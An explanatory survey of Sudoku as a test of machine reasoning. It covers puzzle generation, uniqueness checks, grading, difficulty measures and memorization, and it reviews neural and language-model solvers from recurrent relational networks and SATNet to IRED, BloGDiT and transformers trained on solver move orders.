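# Sudoku and Sudoku Variants as a Test of Language-Model Reasoning

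## How Sudoku puzzles are made, solved and checked

Sudoku is a number puzzle on a 9×9 grid divided into nine 3×3 boxes. Some cells start with a digit, called a given. The solver fills the remaining cells so that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. McGuire, Tugemann and Civario explain in *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku* (2012) that the publisher Nikoli introduced the puzzle in Japan in the 1980s and that, by convention, a proper puzzle has exactly one solution.

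Researchers have used Sudoku since the mid-2010s to test neural networks and since 2023 to test language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots. They use it mostly for practical reasons. The rules fit in one sentence, a computer can produce as many puzzles as they need, and every answer is clearly right or wrong.

### The rules as a constraint satisfaction problem

Simonis (2005), in *Sudoku as a Constraint Problem*, remarked that thousands of newspaper readers were doing constraint programming every day without knowing it. A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints that say which combinations of values are allowed. A solution gives every variable a value and breaks no constraint. Standard Sudoku, the version with only the row, column and box rules, fits this mould directly. Write $x_{r,c}$ for the digit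 in row $r$ and column $c$. Then there are:

- 81 variables $x_{r,c}$, each with the domain $\{1,\dots,9\}$;
- 27 "all different" conditions, one for each row, column and box, such as $\text{AllDifferent}(x_{1,1}, x_{1,2}, \dots, x_{1,9})$ for the top row;
- one equation $x_{r,c} = g_{r,c}$ for each given.

The rule for each row, column and box is that its nine cells must all differ, which means each digit from 1 to 9 appears exactly once. The rule can also be written as a list of pairs of cells that must differ. Each of the 27 groups contains 36 pairs, for a total of 972, but 162 of those are repeats because two cells can share both a box and a row or column. That leaves 810 distinct pairs.

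### Solving a 4×4 puzzle by hand

The same rules work on a 4×4 grid with 2×2 boxes and the digits 1 to 4. The puzzle below has five givens, in bold. Every other cell lists its candidates, the digits that do not already appear in its row, column or box. The label r1c4 means row 1, column 4.

| | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 3 4 | 2 4 | **1** | 4 |
| r2 | 1 3 4 | 1 4 | 3 4 | **2** |
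| r3 | 1 4 | **3** | 2 4 | 1 4 |
| r4 | **2** | 1 4 | 4 | **3** |

Two cells have only one candidate, r1c4 and r4c3, and both must be 4. This removes 4 from the other cells in their rows, columns and boxes, and six more cells drop to one candidate: r1c1 is 3, r1c2 is 2, r2c3 is 3, r3c3 is 2, and both r3c4 and r4c2 are 1. Then r2c2 and r3c1 must be 4, which leaves 1 for r2c1.

Solvers call a cell with one candidate left a naked single. The hidden single technique starts from the digit instead of the cell. In the top-left box, the digit 2 cannot go in row 2 or column 1, because both already have a 2. The 2 must therefore go in r1c2, even though that cell still had two candidates.

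Backtracking reaches the same grid by trial and error. Starting again from the five givens, the solver guesses 4 for the top-left cell. r1c4 then has a 1 and a 4 in its row and a 2 and a 3 in its column, so no digit fits there. The solver replaces the guess with the only other candidate, 3, and the rest follows by elimination. A full backtracking program guesses cell after cell in this way and backs up whenever it reaches a contradiction.

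The first way of solving also proves that the solution is unique. At every step only one digit could go in the cell, so any completed grid that keeps the five givens must have the same digits in the eleven filled cells. Williams (2026), in *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty*, credits J. Scott Provan with the general result that if naked and hidden singles are enough to finish a puzzle, its solution is unique.

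Erase the 3 in the bottom-right corner, though, and the proof collapses. No cell starts with a single candidate any more. Hidden singles still place two 2s, at r1c2 and r3c3, and then nothing else is forced. Guessing 3 in the top-left cell leads to the grid on the left, guessing 4 leads to the one on the right, and both are legal:

```
3 2 | 1 4        4 2 | 1 3
1 4 | 3 2        3 1 | 4 2
----+----        ----+----
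4 3 | 2 1        1 3 | 2 4
2 1 | 4 3        2 4 | 3 1
```

So those four givens do not make a proper puzzle.

### From a filled grid to a puzzle

A generator runs this procedure in reverse. It fills a grid with a random legal solution and deletes a digit. A solver program then checks whether the puzzle now has a second solution. If it does, the generator puts the digit back and tries deleting another. The intended solution is already known because the generator started from it.

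There are two common ways to run the check. A program can search for solutions and stop as soon as it finds two. Or it can take the known solution $s$, add a demand that the new grid differ from it somewhere, and try to show that no such grid exists. Williams writes the demand as a single inequality. Let $y_{r,c,k}$ be 1 if the cell in row $r$ and column $c$ holds the digit $k$, and 0 otherwise. Then

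$$\sum_{r,c} y_{r,c,s_{r,c}} \le 80$$

means that at most 80 of the 81 cells agree with $s$. If no grid meets this condition along with the rules and the givens, $s$ is the only solution.

Williams used a public set of 32,000 puzzles, with 500 at every number of givens from 17 to 80. For puzzles with 24 or more givens, the set's generator deleted digits from random filled grids. For those with 17 to 23, it started from known 17-given puzzles collected by the mathematician Gordon Royle, transformed them with the symmetries described below, and added correct digits when more than 17 givens were needed. McGuire and colleagues count about 5.5 billion essentially different filled grids, and Royle's puzzles come from only 46,294 of them, roughly one in 118,000, so random deletion would be a poor way to reach 17 givens.

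Seventeen is also the minimum number of givens. McGuire and colleagues proved this by computer, searching every essentially different grid for a 16-given puzzle and finding none, which took about 800 processor-years. Their search relied on what they call unavoidable sets. The ten cells in which the two 4×4 grids above differ form such a set. Every proper puzzle with either grid as its solution must print at least one of those cells, because otherwise the other grid would solve it too. Once a program has listed many unavoidable sets in a grid, it only needs to examine selections of 16 cells that include at least one cell from each set. A weaker bound of eight givens can be proved without a computer. With only seven, at least two digits are missing from the puzzle, and swapping those two throughout any solution gives another solution.

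There are about 6.7 × 10²¹ filled Sudoku grids, and each can be made into a great many puzzles, so a tester can generate a new set for every experiment.

### Marking an answer

A short program can grade a completed grid. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions: the rows, the columns and the boxes must each contain every digit once, and the answer must match the givens. Without the last condition, a model could get full marks by returning any valid grid it had memorized.

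A Sudoku answer gets the same verdict every time it is checked. Many other tests of language models need a person or a second language model to judge the answer, so the score depends partly on how reliable the judge is. Uniqueness also matters for grading, at least when the grader compares an answer with a stored solution. If a tester had used the four-given puzzle above and stored the left-hand grid, a model that returned the right-hand grid would have lost the point for a correct answer.

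Papers often report two scores. The solve rate is the share of puzzles completed with every cell correct. Cell accuracy is the share of cells filled correctly, and it can be much higher. If a system fills each blank correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will solve about 61% of puzzles with 50 blanks. At 95% per blank, it will solve about 8%. Cell accuracy also depends on whether the count includes the givens. On a puzzle with 30 givens, a program that copied them and filled the other 51 cells at random would get about 44% of the grid right on average.

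### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Sudoku generalises to a grid of $n^2 \times n^2$ cells with boxes of $n \times n$ and the numbers 1 to $n^2$. The newspaper puzzle is the case $n=3$, while $n=2$ gives a 4×4 grid and $n=4$ a 16×16 grid. *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application to Puzzles* (Yato and Seta, 2003) proves that this general problem, under its older name Number Place, is NP-complete. This means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and that any other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can be translated into a Sudoku. No known method solves every such Sudoku in time that grows only as a power of the grid size.

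Their result is stronger, a property called ASP-completeness ("another solution problem"). *ASP-Completeness Proofs of Puzzles Using the T-Metacell Framework* (2025) explains that this makes it NP-complete to decide whether a solution exists, and also to find another solution when one is already known, which is the generator's uniqueness check. Counting the solutions is hard in a corresponding sense.

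NP-completeness describes how effort grows with the size of the grid, so it doesn't make the 9×9 newspaper puzzle hard. There are finitely many 9×9 puzzles, and in principle a very large table could hold every answer. *When Natural Variables Are Not Enough* (Williams, 2026) makes this point, and McGuire and colleagues make a similar one about a related problem at a fixed size. In practice, *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles* (Pelánek, 2014) notes that it is fairly simple to write a program that combines elimination with backtracking and solves a thousand 9×9 puzzles in under a second. Sudoku's NP-completeness is therefore a bad reason to be impressed by a model that solves a 9×9 grid.

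The theorem also concerns the worst case, whereas puzzles solvable with naked and hidden singles alone take polynomial time at any size. For large puzzles made from random grids, *Packing Latin squares into sudoku puzzles* (11011110 blog, 2026) reports a proof that almost all $n^2 \times n^2$ puzzles need nearly every cell as a given.

### Three measures of difficulty

The most obvious measure of a puzzle's difficulty is the number of givens, on the assumption that fewer givens make it harder. Another is the number of times a backtracking program has to undo a guess. A third is the difficulty of the techniques a person would need to solve the puzzle. The program Sudoku Explainer, for instance, rates each technique (1.2 for a hidden single, 2.3 for a naked single, more for complex chains of inference) and scores a puzzle by the hardest one it requires.

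Pelánek compared all three measures with the time people took to solve the puzzles. He used 1,089 puzzles from one website, with an average of 131 solvers each, and 731 from another, with an average of 1,307. The table gives the correlation of each measure with mean solving time, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

| Measure | fed-sudoku.eu | sudoku.org.uk |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking steps | 0.16 | 0.25 |
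| Number of givens | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Hardest technique needed | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The number of steps a backtracking search takes predicts human effort worse than the number of givens does. The techniques a puzzle requires predict it much better, but even among puzzles that need only singles, some took people more than twice as long as others. Pelánek attributes part of this difference to how many cells can be filled at any moment, because finding one of ten such cells is easier than finding one of two.

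The measures can rank puzzles in opposite orders. Williams shows two puzzles with 17 givens, the fewest possible, that can be solved using only naked and hidden singles. He also tested 64 puzzles from a collection that enthusiasts had rated among the hardest. These have 21 to 26 givens, and none has a single at the start. The 17-given puzzles are therefore much easier by technique, even though counting givens would rank them as harder.

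Another weakness of counts of computer effort is that they depend on the program. A simple backtracker that fills the 4×4 puzzle above from left to right and top to bottom makes no mistakes if it tries digits in ascending order. If it tries them in descending order, it reaches a cell with no legal digit four times before it finishes. Williams found a similar dependence on a larger scale with an industrial solver, measuring elementary calculation steps instead of retreats. With the rules written as one set of inequalities, the solver took anywhere from zero to more than four million steps to find the solution to a 17-given puzzle. With a different set, it took zero steps for all 32,000 puzzles. Adding a correct given, which can only help a person, once raised the count from 5,690 to 55,415.

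Even difficulty measures designed to be universal give different ratings. *Toward a Universal Characterization of Sudoku Puzzle Difficulty* (2025) rates the same five "Extreme" puzzles as medium on a scale based on the behaviour of a mathematical solver, and as hard on a scale meant to reflect the steps of solving. A claim that a model can handle "hard Sudoku" therefore means little unless we know which measure was used to choose the puzzles.

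### Symmetries and memorization

Some changes make a puzzle look different without changing its logic. The digits are only labels, so replacing every 2 with a 3 and every 3 with a 2 has no effect on the logic. Neither does swapping two rows within a band (the set of three rows that runs through the same boxes), swapping whole bands, making the same moves with columns, or flipping the grid along its diagonal. Swapping rows from different bands generally does change the logic, because it changes which digits share a box. Relabelling gives $9!$ versions, rearranging rows and columns gives $6^4$ each, and the flip doubles the total, so a typical puzzle has about 1.2 trillion equivalent versions.

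Swapping the top two rows of the 4×4 example and exchanging its 2s and 3s moves or changes most of the printed digits. Exactly two cells still start with one candidate, now r2c4 and r4c3, and both are still 4. Each step of a human solution has a matching step in the new puzzle, but the amount of work a computer does can change. For one 17-given puzzle, Williams found that relabelling alone made the number of steps needed to prove uniqueness vary between zero and 15,563.

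Because of these symmetries, a test puzzle may be a disguised copy of one in the model's training data, and a search for exact duplicates will miss it. Williams screened for such copies by turning each puzzle into a graph and checking whether any two graphs had the same structure. He found no equivalent pair in the 32,000, but found and removed one duplicate in two well-known public lists of hard puzzles. Testers can also relabel a puzzle deliberately to detect a system that has stored answers, since the stored solution will be wrong for the relabelled copy, while a working method will solve both.

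Testers can keep a model from relying on memorized Sudoku answers by generating new puzzles, but a memorized method is harder to rule out. Elimination and backtracking solve any standard puzzle, and written explanations of both are easy to find. A model that solves a new 9×9 grid has carried out a long procedure without error, which is an achievement, but a tester cannot tell from the result whether the model worked out the procedure or learned it in training. In *Sudoku-Bench*, Seely, Imajuku and colleagues (2025) criticize many benchmarks for rewarding remembered solution templates of this kind. They therefore use variants, which are puzzles with extra or altered rules. The first deduction in a variant, called the break-in, often depends on an interaction of rules that the solver has not met before.

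## Neural networks trained to solve Sudoku, 2016 to 2020

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one on Sudoku, a researcher feeds it a puzzle, compares its output with the stored solution, changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error (the loss), and repeats this many thousands of times. Between 2016 and 2020, several groups trained networks this way and reported solve rates above 95%, mostly on puzzles very similar to the training puzzles.

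### The grid as a picture

*Can Convolutional Neural Networks Crack Sudoku Puzzles?* (Park, 2018) treated the grid as a 9×9 image and used a convolutional network, a type developed for recognising pictures, which computes each new value from a small patch of neighbouring cells. Park trained it on a million puzzles that he generated and shared on the data site Kaggle, and tested it on 30 puzzles from a puzzle website. *Recurrent Relational Networks* (Palm, Paquet and Winther, 2017) describes an earlier posting of the same project as a network with ten convolutional layers that was run repeatedly, with the most probable digit entered in the grid after each run.

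Park reported 1,345 correct digits in 1,568 blanks, a cell accuracy of 86%. His puzzle-by-puzzle list shows 21 complete solutions, a solve rate of 70%. If the errors had been independent, fewer than one board in a thousand would have been solved. Instead, all 223 errors fall on nine boards, and on the worst of these the network filled only 15 of 56 blanks correctly. Such clustering is expected when a program never revises a digit, because one wrong entry affects every later prediction.

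The website's difficulty labels were a poor guide to which puzzles the network would fail to solve. It solved five of the six "evil" puzzles but only two of the six "hard" ones. The number of givens was a better predictor. The network solved all 11 puzzles with 30 or more givens and 10 of the 19 with fewer. The test was very small, however, with only 30 puzzles.

The Kaggle puzzles are easy because they start with many digits filled in. *Matrix Shuffle-Exchange Networks for Hard 2D Tasks* (2020) reports that they have 24 to 36 givens and that its network solved every test puzzle in the set. Puzzles with that many givens usually have several forced cells at any moment, so a program can often solve them by repeatedly filling in the cell it rates most certain, without revising earlier entries.

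A convolutional network has to learn from training that two cells at opposite ends of a row affect each other. OptNet, which Brandon Amos and Zico Kolter published in 2017, was the first attempt at Sudoku with a network layer that solves an optimization problem. The layer minimizes a quadratic function under linear constraints, and training can adjust the constraints. OptNet learned 4×4 Sudoku and outperformed a convolutional network at it, but Amos told Palm and colleagues that it had computational trouble scaling to 9×9.

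### Messages between cells

Palm and colleagues' recurrent relational network treats the puzzle as a graph with 81 nodes, one per cell, and joins two cells whenever they share a row, column or box. Each cell has 20 neighbours, so the graph has 810 edges. The designers supply this graph, but the network has to learn from solved puzzles that joined cells must hold different digits.

Every cell $j$ has a hidden state $h_j$, a list of numbers that the network updates at each step $t$. The state starts as $x_j$, an encoding of the cell's row, column and given digit (or blank). Each step then goes as follows.

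1. Every cell sends a message to each of its neighbours. The message from cell $i$ to cell $j$ is $m_{ij}^t = f(h_i^{t-1}, h_j^{t-1})$, where $f$ is a small neural network.
2. Cell $j$ adds up its 20 incoming messages: $m_j^t = \sum_{i \in N(j)} m_{ij}^t$.
3. A second small network computes the new state, $h_j^t = g(h_j^{t-1}, x_j, m_j^t)$. The original $x_j$ goes in again at every step, so the state does not have to preserve it.
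4. A final function turns the state into nine probabilities, one per digit: $o_j^t = r(h_j^t)$.

The network uses the same $f$, $g$ and $r$ for every cell and every step, so it needs only about 201,000 parameters. At each step it passes 1,620 messages, one in each direction along every edge.

The 4×4 puzzle with five givens shows why the steps have to repeat. If each message only ruled out a settled cell's digit in a neighbouring cell, the first round would settle two cells, the second six, the third two and the fourth the last one. A network limited to one round would have to do all of this at once. Palm and colleagues trained a one-step version of their network on 9×9 puzzles, and it solved none of those with 17 givens.

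They also measured the loss after every step instead of only at the end. If $y_i$ is the correct digit for cell $i$, the loss at step $t$ is

$$l^t = -\sum_{i=1}^{81} \log o_i^t[y_i],$$

which is small when the network gives the correct digits high probability. The correct digits are the same at every step, so training rewards a procedure that reaches the solution and then stays there. A version with a loss only at the last step was harder to train, performed worse and did not settle in this way.

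They built their data from Gordon Royle's collection, which then held 49,151 puzzles with 17 givens, and set 10,000 of them aside as a test pool. They drew puzzles from each pool, added between 0 and 17 correct digits to each puzzle, and relabelled the digits at random. This gave 180,000 training puzzles and 18,000 test puzzles, with 1,000 test puzzles for each number of givens from 17 to 34.

The researchers trained the network with 32 steps. On 1,000 test puzzles with exactly 17 givens, it solved 94.1% at 32 steps and the often-quoted 96.6% at 64. Sampling error alone is about one percentage point either way. With more givens, the solve rate quickly approached 100%, so Palm's network would have scored above 96.6% over the whole range of 17 to 34 givens. *Matrix Shuffle-Exchange Networks* nevertheless lists 96.6% for both its own network and Palm's under "17-34" givens.

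Puzzles with 17 givens are the sparsest Sudokus, but Williams's examples show that they can be easy, so calling them the hardest is the weakest part of Palm and colleagues' claim. The comparison table in their paper also lists a hand-designed message-passing method, with no learning, that solved 92.5% of 17-given puzzles. The network's achievement was to learn a procedure of this kind from examples.

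When the researchers blanked out the row and column information in the trained network, it solved 96.7% of the puzzles, one more than before. It was relying on the graph alone, so swapping two rows within a band could not affect its performance. This supports the idea that it learned something general.

### SATNet and the unwritten rules

*Recurrent Relational Networks* still requires a person to specify the graph. *SATNet* (2019), by Po-Wei Wang, Priya Donti, Bryan Wilder and Zico Kolter, removes this requirement. It receives a puzzle as a flat list of 729 true-or-false values, one for each digit in each cell, with no indication of which values belong to the same row or box.

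Its central layer is a modified solver for MAXSAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy as many clauses as possible. A clause is a statement such as "r1c1 is not 3, or r1c2 is not 3". Requiring cells in the same row, column or box to differ takes 7,290 such clauses, nine for each of the 810 pairs of cells. An ordinary MAXSAT solver cannot be used inside a trained network, because training depends on small changes in values, which true-or-false values do not allow.

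SATNet therefore relaxes the problem. It replaces each true-or-false variable with a vector $v_i$ of length 1. A fixed vector $v_\top$ stands for "true", the opposite vector stands for "false", and directions in between represent degrees of uncertainty. The givens fix some of the vectors, and the layer turns the others to make

$$\langle S^{\top}S,\; V^{\top}V \rangle$$

as small as possible. The columns of $V$ are the vectors, and the matrix $S$ encodes the clauses. In a MAXSAT problem that a person writes out, the entries of $S$ record whether a variable appears in a clause, and whether with a "not". In SATNet these entries are parameters. The layer finds a solution, the angle between $v_i$ and $v_\top$ gives the probability that each value is true, and training adjusts $S$ whenever the answer is wrong. What SATNet learns is therefore a set of weighted, approximate clauses.

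After training on 9,000 puzzles, SATNet solved 98.3% of 1,000 new ones. Wang and colleagues then scrambled the positions of the cells, which would ruin any method that depends on which cells are next to each other, and SATNet again solved 98.3%. They also trained OptNet for a few days and saw little progress. They concluded that SATNet could "truly learn the logical relationships between discrete variables".

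The scrambling test shows that SATNet had not relied on the layout of the grid. It did not measure performance on puzzles with fewer givens, and SATNet later did very badly on those.

### Handwritten digits and leaked labels

Conventional programs already solve 9×9 Sudokus almost instantly, but a learned solver is attractive because researchers can attach it to a network that reads images and train the two together. The SATNet team tried this with visual Sudoku, in which the givens are pictures of handwritten digits. A convolutional network processed the pictures and passed its predictions to the SATNet layer.

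The combined system solved 63.2% of the test boards. This is better than it sounds, because a board has about 36 givens, and a digit reader that is right 99% of the time would read all of them correctly on only about 70% of boards. The result would have been remarkable if the system had learned both to read digits and to solve Sudoku from only pictures and finished boards.

SATNet was trained to produce the complete board, which includes the givens, so the labels used to train it to fill the blanks could also train its image reader to recognize the digits in the pictures. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2023), first presented in 2020, identified this leakage. Symbol grounding here means connecting a picture of a 7 with the symbol 7. Without the leaked labels, SATNet's solve rate on visual Sudoku falls to 0%. Zhun Yang, Adam Ishay and Joohyung Lee report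 the same 0% in *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023), along with digit-level accuracies of about 11%, the rate expected from guessing among nine digits.

The reply, *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (2021), argues that any system that solves Sudoku from pictures must internally do some version of reading the board and then solving it. Its method prepares the image reader before training the two parts together. When Yang, Ishay and Lee tested this improved SATNet without digit labels, it solved 64.8% of the visual boards, slightly more than the original had solved with labels. When they trained it on visual boards with 17 to 34 givens, it solved none.

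So the repair worked, at least on easy boards, and the original claim about learning from pictures was wrong. The leakage does not affect SATNet's 98.3% result on ordinary digits, which required no image recognition.

### From easy puzzles to sparse ones

The rules of Sudoku are the same however many givens a puzzle has, so a network that has learned them from easy puzzles should at least make a decent attempt at sparse ones. *Blocked Gibbs meets Diffusion Transformers* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects results that test this. The learned solvers were trained on SATNet's puzzles and then tested on both SATNet's test set and Palm's, which has sparser puzzles.

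| Solver | What the designers supply | SATNet test set (31–42 givens) | Palm test set (17–34 givens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATNet | Solved puzzles | 98.3% | 3.2% |
| Recurrent relational network | Solved puzzles and the cell graph | 99.8% | 28.6% |
| Recurrent Transformer | Solved puzzles | 100% | 32.9% |
| IRED | Solved puzzles | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| ConsFormer | Unsolved puzzles and the rules | 100% | 77.7% |
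| BloGDiT | Unsolved puzzles and the rules | 100% | 94.1% |
| OR-Tools (conventional solver) | The rules, no training | 100% | 100% |

Most of these numbers come from an earlier paper by the same authors, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), *Self-Supervised Transformers as Iterative Solution Improvers for Constraint Satisfaction*. The SATNet and recurrent relational network figures go back further, to Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024), *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*. The 2025 paper describes the two ranges as numbers of missing digits, which would make Palm's set the easy one, but Palm's account of how he built the data rules out that reading. Sources also disagree about how many givens SATNet's puzzles have, and *Matrix Shuffle-Exchange Networks* reports 27 to 37.

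The recurrent relational network solved 96.6% of the sparsest puzzles in Palm's experiment but only 28.6% of SATNet's test puzzles, which are easier on average. The design was the same, so the training data must account for most of the difference. Palm's network trained on 180,000 puzzles, some with as few as 17 givens. SATNet's training set has 9,000 puzzles, none of them nearly that sparse. Because the training sets differ in both size and difficulty, the comparison cannot show how much each factor matters.

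Even 28.6% may overstate the transfer. Puzzles with 31 to 34 givens fall in both ranges and make up 22% of Palm's test set, so a solver could score 22% by solving every puzzle with a familiar number of givens and no others.

SATNet does not reach even that level. Its 3.2% success rate on the full test set is about 576 of 18,000 puzzles. Even if all of them had 31 to 34 givens, SATNet would still have failed on more than 85% of the puzzles in that group. Either it performed poorly near the low end of the range of givens it was trained on, or the two collections differ in some way other than the number of givens.

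This is hard to reconcile with the claim that SATNet had learned the rules. Correct clauses would still be correct for a puzzle with 17 givens, and OR-Tools, Google's constraint solver, gets 100% when it starts from the written rules. The 3.2% figure is consistent with two explanations. SATNet's learned clauses may have been good enough only for easy boards, or the clauses may have been adequate but the relaxed solver, which cannot guess and backtrack, could not find solutions from so few givens.

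### Better transfer, with more help

IRED, the system of Du and colleagues, learns to score answers instead of producing them directly. For a puzzle $x$ and a proposed grid $y$, a network computes an "energy" $E_\theta(x,y)$ that should be lowest when $y$ is the solution. To solve a puzzle, IRED starts with random values and repeatedly moves $y$ downhill:

$$y^t = y^{t-1} - \lambda \nabla_y E_\theta(x, y^{t-1}).$$

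IRED keeps a move only if it lowers the energy. A single energy function tends to have many dips where this process can get stuck, so IRED learns ten functions, from smooth to sharp, and uses them in order. Training also includes deliberately corrupted boards, which IRED learns to give higher energy than the correct one.

More downhill steps help greatly on the sparse puzzles but only slightly on the easy ones. Without the repeated steps or the spoiled boards, IRED solved 45.1% of Palm's set. Adding the steps raised the solve rate to 59.7%, and then adding the spoiled boards raised it to 62.1%. The remaining failures include boards where IRED gives an invalid grid a lower energy than the true solution. Extra steps cannot fix these failures because they move the search toward lower energy, and so toward the invalid grid.

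Du and colleagues also tested visual Sudoku, where IRED solved 98.3% of the easier boards and 46.6% of the harder ones. Their comparison with the recurrent relational network is less reliable, because they report the same two scores for it on pictures as on plain digits, 99.8% and 28.6%, which were probably not measured separately. Yang, Ishay and Lee added an image reader to that network, gave it no digit labels, and got 0%.

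ConsFormer and BloGDiT are a different kind of test, because their designers write the rules into the training. ConsFormer, from the 2025 paper, needs no solved puzzles. For a row of nine cells, let $x_i^{(k)}$ be the probability that cell $i$ holds digit $k$. The penalty for the row is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{9} \left| 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{9} x_i^{(k)} \right|.$$

A correct row has a penalty of 0, while a row with two 5s and no 3 has a penalty of 2, one point for the extra 5 and one for the missing 3. The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It starts with the blanks filled at random, picks some of those cells at random, and learns to change them to reduce the total penalty.

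Xu and colleagues trained ConsFormer to make one such improvement and then applied it thousands of times. It solved 65.9% of Palm's set after 2,000 rounds and 77.7% after 10,000. Revising only some of the cells in each round was important, because the network stalled at about 20% even on the easy puzzles when it revised every blank at once. More rounds do not help every network. The Recurrent Transformer, trained with 32 rounds, dropped from 32.9% to 14.0% on Palm's set when the researchers ran it for 2,000. Small recursive models returned to many repeated updates in 2025.

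BloGDiT, the 2026 system, combines this approach with diffusion, in which a network learns to turn random noise into an answer step by step. Ordinary diffusion adjusts every cell a little at each step, but a nearly finished Sudoku usually needs a few cells changed completely and the rest left alone. At each step, BloGDiT selects a block of cells and generates new values for them based on the other cells. The block shrinks from about 90% of the cells to about 50% over the course of the process.

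Most of the improvement comes from this change. Xu and colleagues trained the same transformer with ordinary diffusion, on the same data and with the same number of steps, and it solved 48.6% of Palm's puzzles, compared with 94.1% for BloGDiT. The result also depends on how the cells are chosen. Random blocks gave 88.2%, and blocks that favoured the cells where the network was least certain gave 94.1%. Favouring cells that currently broke a rule gave only 78.3%, perhaps because the digit that caused a conflict is often in another cell. The researchers report the best of these strategies for each type of problem, so the 94.1% is probably slightly too high.

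BloGDiT nearly closes the gap left by SATNet and the recurrent relational network, but it started with the rules. Its success shows that a network can learn from easy puzzles how to search for solutions to sparse ones, but is no evidence that a network can work out the rules from easy puzzles and then apply them to sparse ones. IRED's 62.1% is still the best result in the table for a solver that learned only from solved examples. BloGDiT is also slower than OR-Tools, which solves every puzzle and takes 0.004 seconds per puzzle, compared with BloGDiT's 0.15.

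## Training language models on Sudoku and the order of filling cells, 2023 to 2026

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. Most language models are autoregressive: they write the tokens from left to right and compute a probability for each one from everything that comes before it. For a puzzle $q$ and an answer $x_1,\dots,x_N$,

$$p(x \mid q) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(x_n \mid q, x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}).$$

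Writing from left to right suits a sentence better than a Sudoku grid. Take the top row of the 4×4 puzzle with five givens, which reads blank, blank, 1, blank. The candidates are 3 and 4 for the first cell, 2 and 4 for the second, and only 4 for the last. A person starts with the last cell, which leaves 3 for the first cell and 2 for the second. A model that writes the row from left to right has to choose between 3 and 4 for the first cell before it fills the last. If it writes 4, the last cell has no legal digit left, and the model cannot go back and change its choice.

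A proper puzzle has only one solution, so a model that worked out enough of the grid before writing its first digit would avoid this problem. But it would have to do that work in the computation for a single token, which on a 9×9 grid can mean dozens of linked deductions. A model that writes out its reasoning before copying the finished grid avoids most of the problem. The small models in most of the experiments below write only cells and digits, so the order matters a great deal for them.

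Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Autoregression*, measured how early commitment hurt their autoregressive model's performance in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote three equations per answer. The first was arithmetically false in 0.2% of cases, the second in 7.2% and the third in 48.9%. An earlier choice had often made the target unreachable, and the model then wrote a false last equation to reach it, such as 11 + 64 = 87.

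### Search from outside the model

Long (2023), in *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought*, tried to solve Sudoku puzzles by wrapping a search program around OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. The program gives the model a partly filled grid and prompts it for the next step. A rule-based checker then tests the reply. If the grid is illegal, or the program has already tried more than five continuations from it, a controller returns to the previous grid. The search stops after 100 rounds.

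Long's puzzles, which he called Sudokus, had row and column rules but no boxes. He used ten puzzles of each size, and the search solved all ten at 3×3, nine at 4×4 and eight at 5×5. Without the search, the same model with worked examples in its prompt solved at best nine of the 3×3 puzzles and about half of the larger ones.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the model. The search had up to 100 rounds and a checker that never made a mistake. The row and column rules allow only 12 ways to fill a 3×3 grid and 576 ways to fill a 4×4 one, so a program that proposed random digits might also have done well with the same checker. Long did not test such a program. He suspects that the search failed on one 4×4 puzzle because of its simple controller, which cannot detect whether a legal grid can still be completed. *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach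 to Searching for the Most Promising* (2024) tested a later tree search on the same 30 puzzles.

### Training on a solver's moves

Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, kept the left-to-right model but changed its output format. The model writes each cell as three tokens giving the row, column and digit, so "1 4 4" means that row 1, column 4 holds a 4. Because the model names the position before the digit, it can fill the cells in any order while still writing from left to right.

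The researchers took puzzles from a Kaggle collection of three million, compiled by David Radcliffe, and ran them through a solver that uses seven human techniques. Two of the techniques, naked and hidden singles, enter digits, and the other five only remove candidates. They threw out every puzzle the solver could not finish, so none of the remaining 1.9 million requires a guess. They then trained a transformer with 42 million parameters from scratch on 1.8 million of these. Each training example listed the givens first and then the blanks in one of three orders.

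| Order of the blanks in training | Cell accuracy (blanks only) | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 52% | about 1% |
| Row by row from the top left | 58.64% | 7.2% |
| The solver's order | 94.23% | 87.18% |
| The solver's order, with beam search | 98.03% | 94.21% |

Beam search keeps several partial answers (five in the last row of the table) and drops the least probable ones as it goes, so one poor early choice need not ruin the grid. The increase from 7.2% to 87.18% came from the order of the training data, without beam search. The training data did not include the eliminations that led the solver to each digit.

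To test what the training order taught, Shah and colleagues had the solver choose each cell and asked the model only for the digit. With this help, the model trained on the solver's order got 99.02% of cells right, so most of its mistakes without the help came from choosing a cell too early. The model trained on a random order reached only 54.57%, about three percentage points more than without the help. It had practised on cells of every difficulty and had not learned even the easy ones properly. The model trained on the solver's order tended to overlook cells whose digits follow from the box rule. The researchers suspect this is because the notation gives a cell's row and column but not its box.

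General-purpose models did far worse at the time. Shah and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro four solved puzzles as examples, and neither model solved any of the 3,000 test puzzles.

Using beam search, their network also solved 95.43% of Palm's 18,000 puzzles. They call this comparable to the recurrent relational network's 96.6%, although that figure covers only the puzzles with 17 givens. The result is still impressive because the model had trained on a different collection and was not given the graph of which cells affect each other.

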